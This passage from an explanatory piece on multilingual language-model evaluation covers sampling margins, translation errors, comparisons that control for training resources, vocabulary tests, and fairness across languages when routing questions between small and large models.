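Developers should next record the properties of each language and where they found them. For Turkish, the entry might be Latin script, SOV order according to WALS, agglutinative according to a named grammar, and a byte premium of 1.04. They should also record the database version, because values can change between versions, as they did in URIEL. If a database has no value for a language, developers should mark the value as unknown and leave the language out of the group averages.

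Morphological categories such as agglutinative and fusional may be too coarse to mean much, so a report can add a graded measure, such as the type/token ratio or accessor variety calculated on parallel text. If a gap between agglutinative and fusional languages is real, scores should usually also fall as the graded measure rises. If they don't, the gap may depend on where the boundary between the two types is set.

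The central part of the publication is a table with each language's score, the number of questions and the metric. For free-form answers, the table should also include the share of answers that the grading program couldn't read. Without that column, the formatting problems that Enevoldsen and colleagues found in Marathi would look like weakness in mathematics.

This table is mostly sufficient, and group averages add little beyond another layer of arbitrary choices. If a developer publishes only one thing, it should be this table, because a reader can calculate group averages from it but can't recover it from the averages or from an inequality index.

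Few readers will look up the word order and morphology of 42 languages. They are more likely to draw conclusions from two or three familiar ones. Group averages make the comparison easier, as long as each is printed next to the number of languages in the group. A group of one should appear under the name of its language, because readers could take "weakly prefixing languages: 49.3" for an average over several languages when it is only the score for Swahili.

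### Sampling error for one language

Every score has some uncertainty because the test contains only a sample of possible questions. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the 95% margin is about

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, has 900 questions in each of 122 language variants. For a model with 80% accuracy in one language, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 900) = 0.026, or 2.6 points. If the errors in two languages are independent, the margin for the difference between their scores is about 3.7 points.

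Belebele asks the same questions in every language, and a question that is hard in one language is usually hard in the others. A model's errors are therefore correlated across languages, which allows a more precise comparison. For example, a model might score 80% in one language and 76% in another, with 90 questions answered correctly only in the first language and 54 only in the second. The margin of error on the four-point difference is then 2.6 points. If the two sets of answers were treated as independent, the margin would be 3.8 points, and the difference would be barely detectable.

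In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) use this property of Belebele and two other parallel tests. To estimate their margins, they draw 5,000 random samples of questions, always keeping the language versions of a question together. Outsiders can do the same only if they have the model's answer to each question, which is a good reason for developers to release the answers as well as the scores.

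Making many comparisons is another source of error. With 42 languages there are 861 pairs, and about 43 of them would differ significantly at the usual 5% level even if a model were equally good in every language. Researchers should choose a few comparisons before they see the scores and use a stricter threshold. For five planned comparisons, a simple correction is to test each at 1%, which replaces the 1.96 in the formula with 2.58. Differences they notice afterwards are worth reporting as ideas for the next test.

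### Sampling error for a group of languages

The margin for a group depends on what the group average is supposed to describe. Take two agglutinative languages in which a model scores 84% and 76% on 900 questions each. Their average is 80%, with a margin of about 1.8 points if the errors are independent. That margin applies only to these two languages. If a developer wants to draw a conclusion about agglutinative languages in general, the languages themselves are the sample, and the margin is

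margin = t × s / √k

where k is the number of languages and s is the standard deviation of their scores. The factor t corrects for small samples. It is 12.7 for two languages and 2.4 for eight.

Here s is 5.7 points, so the margin is 12.7 × 5.7 / √2, or about 51 points. The interval runs from 29% to 131%, which is above the maximum possible score, so two languages provide almost no information about the type. More questions would not help, because the uncertainty comes from the difference between the languages. With eight languages and the same standard deviation, the margin would be 4.7 points. Even that margin is too small if the languages are closely related, since Turkish and Azerbaijani provide less information than Turkish and Finnish.

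This also helps with the objection that testing more languages costs too much. A developer with a budget of 5,400 answers could ask 900 questions in six languages or 225 questions in 24. Suppose the true scores of languages of one type have a standard deviation of 8 points, about the spread that Uppadhyay and colleagues found among all their languages. The standard error of the group average is then 3.3 points with six languages and 1.7 with 24, but the margin of error for each language doubles from 2.6 to 5.2 points. Testing more languages is therefore better for studying types, while a developer deciding whether a model is good enough in Turkish would do better to ask more questions per language.

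### Translation errors and scores near the ceiling

The margins above don't account for faulty questions. Suppose a model answers 98% of valid questions correctly in two languages, but 4% of the questions in one of them are so badly translated that it can only guess among four answers. Its score in that language will be 0.96 × 98 + 0.04 × 25, or about 95. The three-point gap comes entirely from the bad translations, and a longer test with the same share of them would make the gap look more certain without shrinking it.

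Such errors matter most when scores are high, as they now are on Global MMLU. The remaining gaps between languages are still worth reporting, because a model that scores 94% in one language and 98% in another makes three times as many mistakes in the first. On the log-odds scale, which regressions for right-or-wrong answers normally use, this gap is as large as the one between 50% and 76%. Either the model is much less reliable in one language or the test is worse in that language, and we can't tell which from the scores.

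Native speakers can check for translation errors with moderate effort. They only need to check the questions that several strong models answer correctly in English but not in the other language. If one of these models scores 94% on 900 questions in that language, there are at most 54 such questions. Checking the same number of randomly chosen questions as well would show how common translation errors are overall.

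A correctly translated question can still be a poor one. Hossen and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues' study introducing Global MMLU as evidence that translated benchmarks can preserve English-centric cultural assumptions and change the ranking of models. Tests written for the speakers of a language, such as MILU, avoid this problem, but their questions differ between languages, which makes scores harder to compare. A developer can use translated tests to compare languages, and tests written for each language to check that a good score also holds for questions that local speakers care about.

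### Comparing languages with similar resources

A gap that remains after these checks may still come from the amount of training data. The following table uses invented numbers to show how this can happen.

| Resource level | Fusional languages | Average | Agglutinative languages | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 86 | 2 | 85 | 1 |
| Low | 2 | 64 | 6 | 65 | −1 |
| All | 8 | 80.5 | 8 | 70 | 10.5 |

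Fusional and agglutinative languages score almost the same at each resource level. Fusional languages are 10.5 points ahead in the last row because six of the eight have plenty of data, while six of the eight agglutinative languages have little. If both resource levels count equally, each type averages 75.

Real data will rarely cancel out so neatly. Matching also makes groups smaller, and two of the averages in the table each cover only two languages, too few to say much about a type. A larger study can use regression with variance decomposition instead. For a system card, it is enough to report the averages for each resource level and the number of languages in each average.

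The result also depends on how the developer measures resources. Outsiders usually have to rely on the size of a web crawl, but a developer can count the training text in each language. The developer should report this amount in bytes, both before and after dividing by the byte premium. The second figure is closer to the amount of content, but the adjustment may also remove part of the effect of morphology.

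Tokenizer fertility is a poor choice for matching languages. If agglutinative languages score lower because the tokenizer splits their long words badly, that is one way morphology affects the model, and comparing languages with equal fertility would hide it. It is better to report fertility separately as a possible explanation.

Matched averages help explain a gap, but they don't make it less of a problem for users. Someone who needs a model for Turkish should look at the Turkish score, whatever its cause.

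### Finding out where the model fails

A low reading comprehension score may result from weak vocabulary, failure to interpret word endings or some other gap in the model's skills. Shorter tests can narrow down the cause. Minimal pairs test whether the model detects agreement errors, and an inflection task tests whether it can produce the right forms. Only the developer can run minimal pairs on most commercial systems, but anyone can prompt a model with an inflection task.

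Vocabulary tests are available for far more languages. Chang and Bafna (2025) built the eight tests in *ChiKhaPo* from existing dictionaries and texts. In the simplest, a model translates single words into or out of English. This test covers 2,746 languages, compared with 212 in the translation collection FLORES+. They found that scores on it correlate with the quality of whole-sentence translation, so a developer can use it as an easy first check where no parallel text exists.

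Translation into English tests whether the model understands a word, and translation out of English tests whether it can produce one. The grading is deliberately lenient about grammar and accepts other inflected forms of the right word. In one example from a Bantu language, *yokusebenza* receives full credit although the reference translation has *yokusebenzela*. This vocabulary test can't measure morphology by itself, but it helps explain failures on an inflection task that uses the same words. A model that passes the vocabulary test but fails the inflection task probably has trouble with the endings, while a model that fails both may have seen too little of the language.

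When Chang and Bafna grade translations into English, they accept synonyms from a large English database, but they have no such database for most other languages. A model may therefore look better at understanding words than at producing them partly because they grade translations into English more generously. Even if a model passes all the short tests, a low reading score could still come from faulty questions, missing knowledge or a kind of grammar that the tests don't cover, rather than from poor reasoning.

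### When averages decide who gets the larger model

Developers use evaluation results to design systems as well as to describe them. Large models are expensive to run, so a company may send every question to a small model first and pass on only those it answers with low confidence. In experiments by Hossen and colleagues, passing on a quarter of the questions reduced running time by 28% to 58% compared with using the large model for all of them. They examined whether such a system treats languages equally.

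They paired a small and a large model from each of three families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The questions came from tests of reading comprehension, knowledge and reasoning, and topic classification in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The system measured the small model's confidence as the difference between the probabilities of its two most likely answers. If they were 0.50 and 0.30, the confidence was 0.20. It then ranked the questions in all four languages together and passed on the half with the lowest confidence. For comparison, Hossen and colleagues passed on the least confident half within each language. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model family and test:

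| Language | Share passed on with one ranking | Accuracy with one ranking | Accuracy with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0% | 61.1 | 62.5 |
| Hindi | 50.9% | 51.9 | 51.6 |
| Bangla | 53.0% | 49.1 | 48.5 |
| Urdu | 52.1% | 47.9 | 47.6 |
| Average | 50.0% | 52.5 | 52.5 |

The two systems have the same average accuracy. But with a single ranking, English speakers get the larger model less often, and their accuracy is 1.4 points lower than with equal shares. Accuracy for the other three languages is slightly higher.

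Differences between languages are much larger in some cases than the averages in the table show. The shares passed on in the most and least favoured languages differed by 30 points with Qwen3 on reading comprehension, but by only 3 with Gemma 3 on topic classification. English had the smallest share in five of the nine cases, Bangla in three and Urdu in one, so it is hard to predict which language will have the smallest share.

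One reason for the uneven treatment is that a small model's confidence is a poor guide to which questions it should forward. On the knowledge and reasoning test, the small models were wrong on 63% to 86% of the fifth of questions they were most confident about, and ranking questions by confidence was hardly better than choosing them at random. If a small model is overconfident in one language, the system will forward few questions in that language, even if the model gets many of them wrong.

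Equal shares are not clearly fairer, though. They widen the average gap between English and Urdu from 13.2 to 14.9 points, because more of the help goes to the language that already has the highest score. In the Qwen3 reading test, they also lower the score of the worst-performing language from 58.1 to 56.3. Hossen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting access to the larger model and final accuracy separately for each language.

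The study can't show whether script or grammar causes the differences in confidence, because the three South Asian languages differ from English in both script and word order. Larger models may also behave differently. A company with its own routing system can easily check for the problem by counting how many questions the system passes on in each language.
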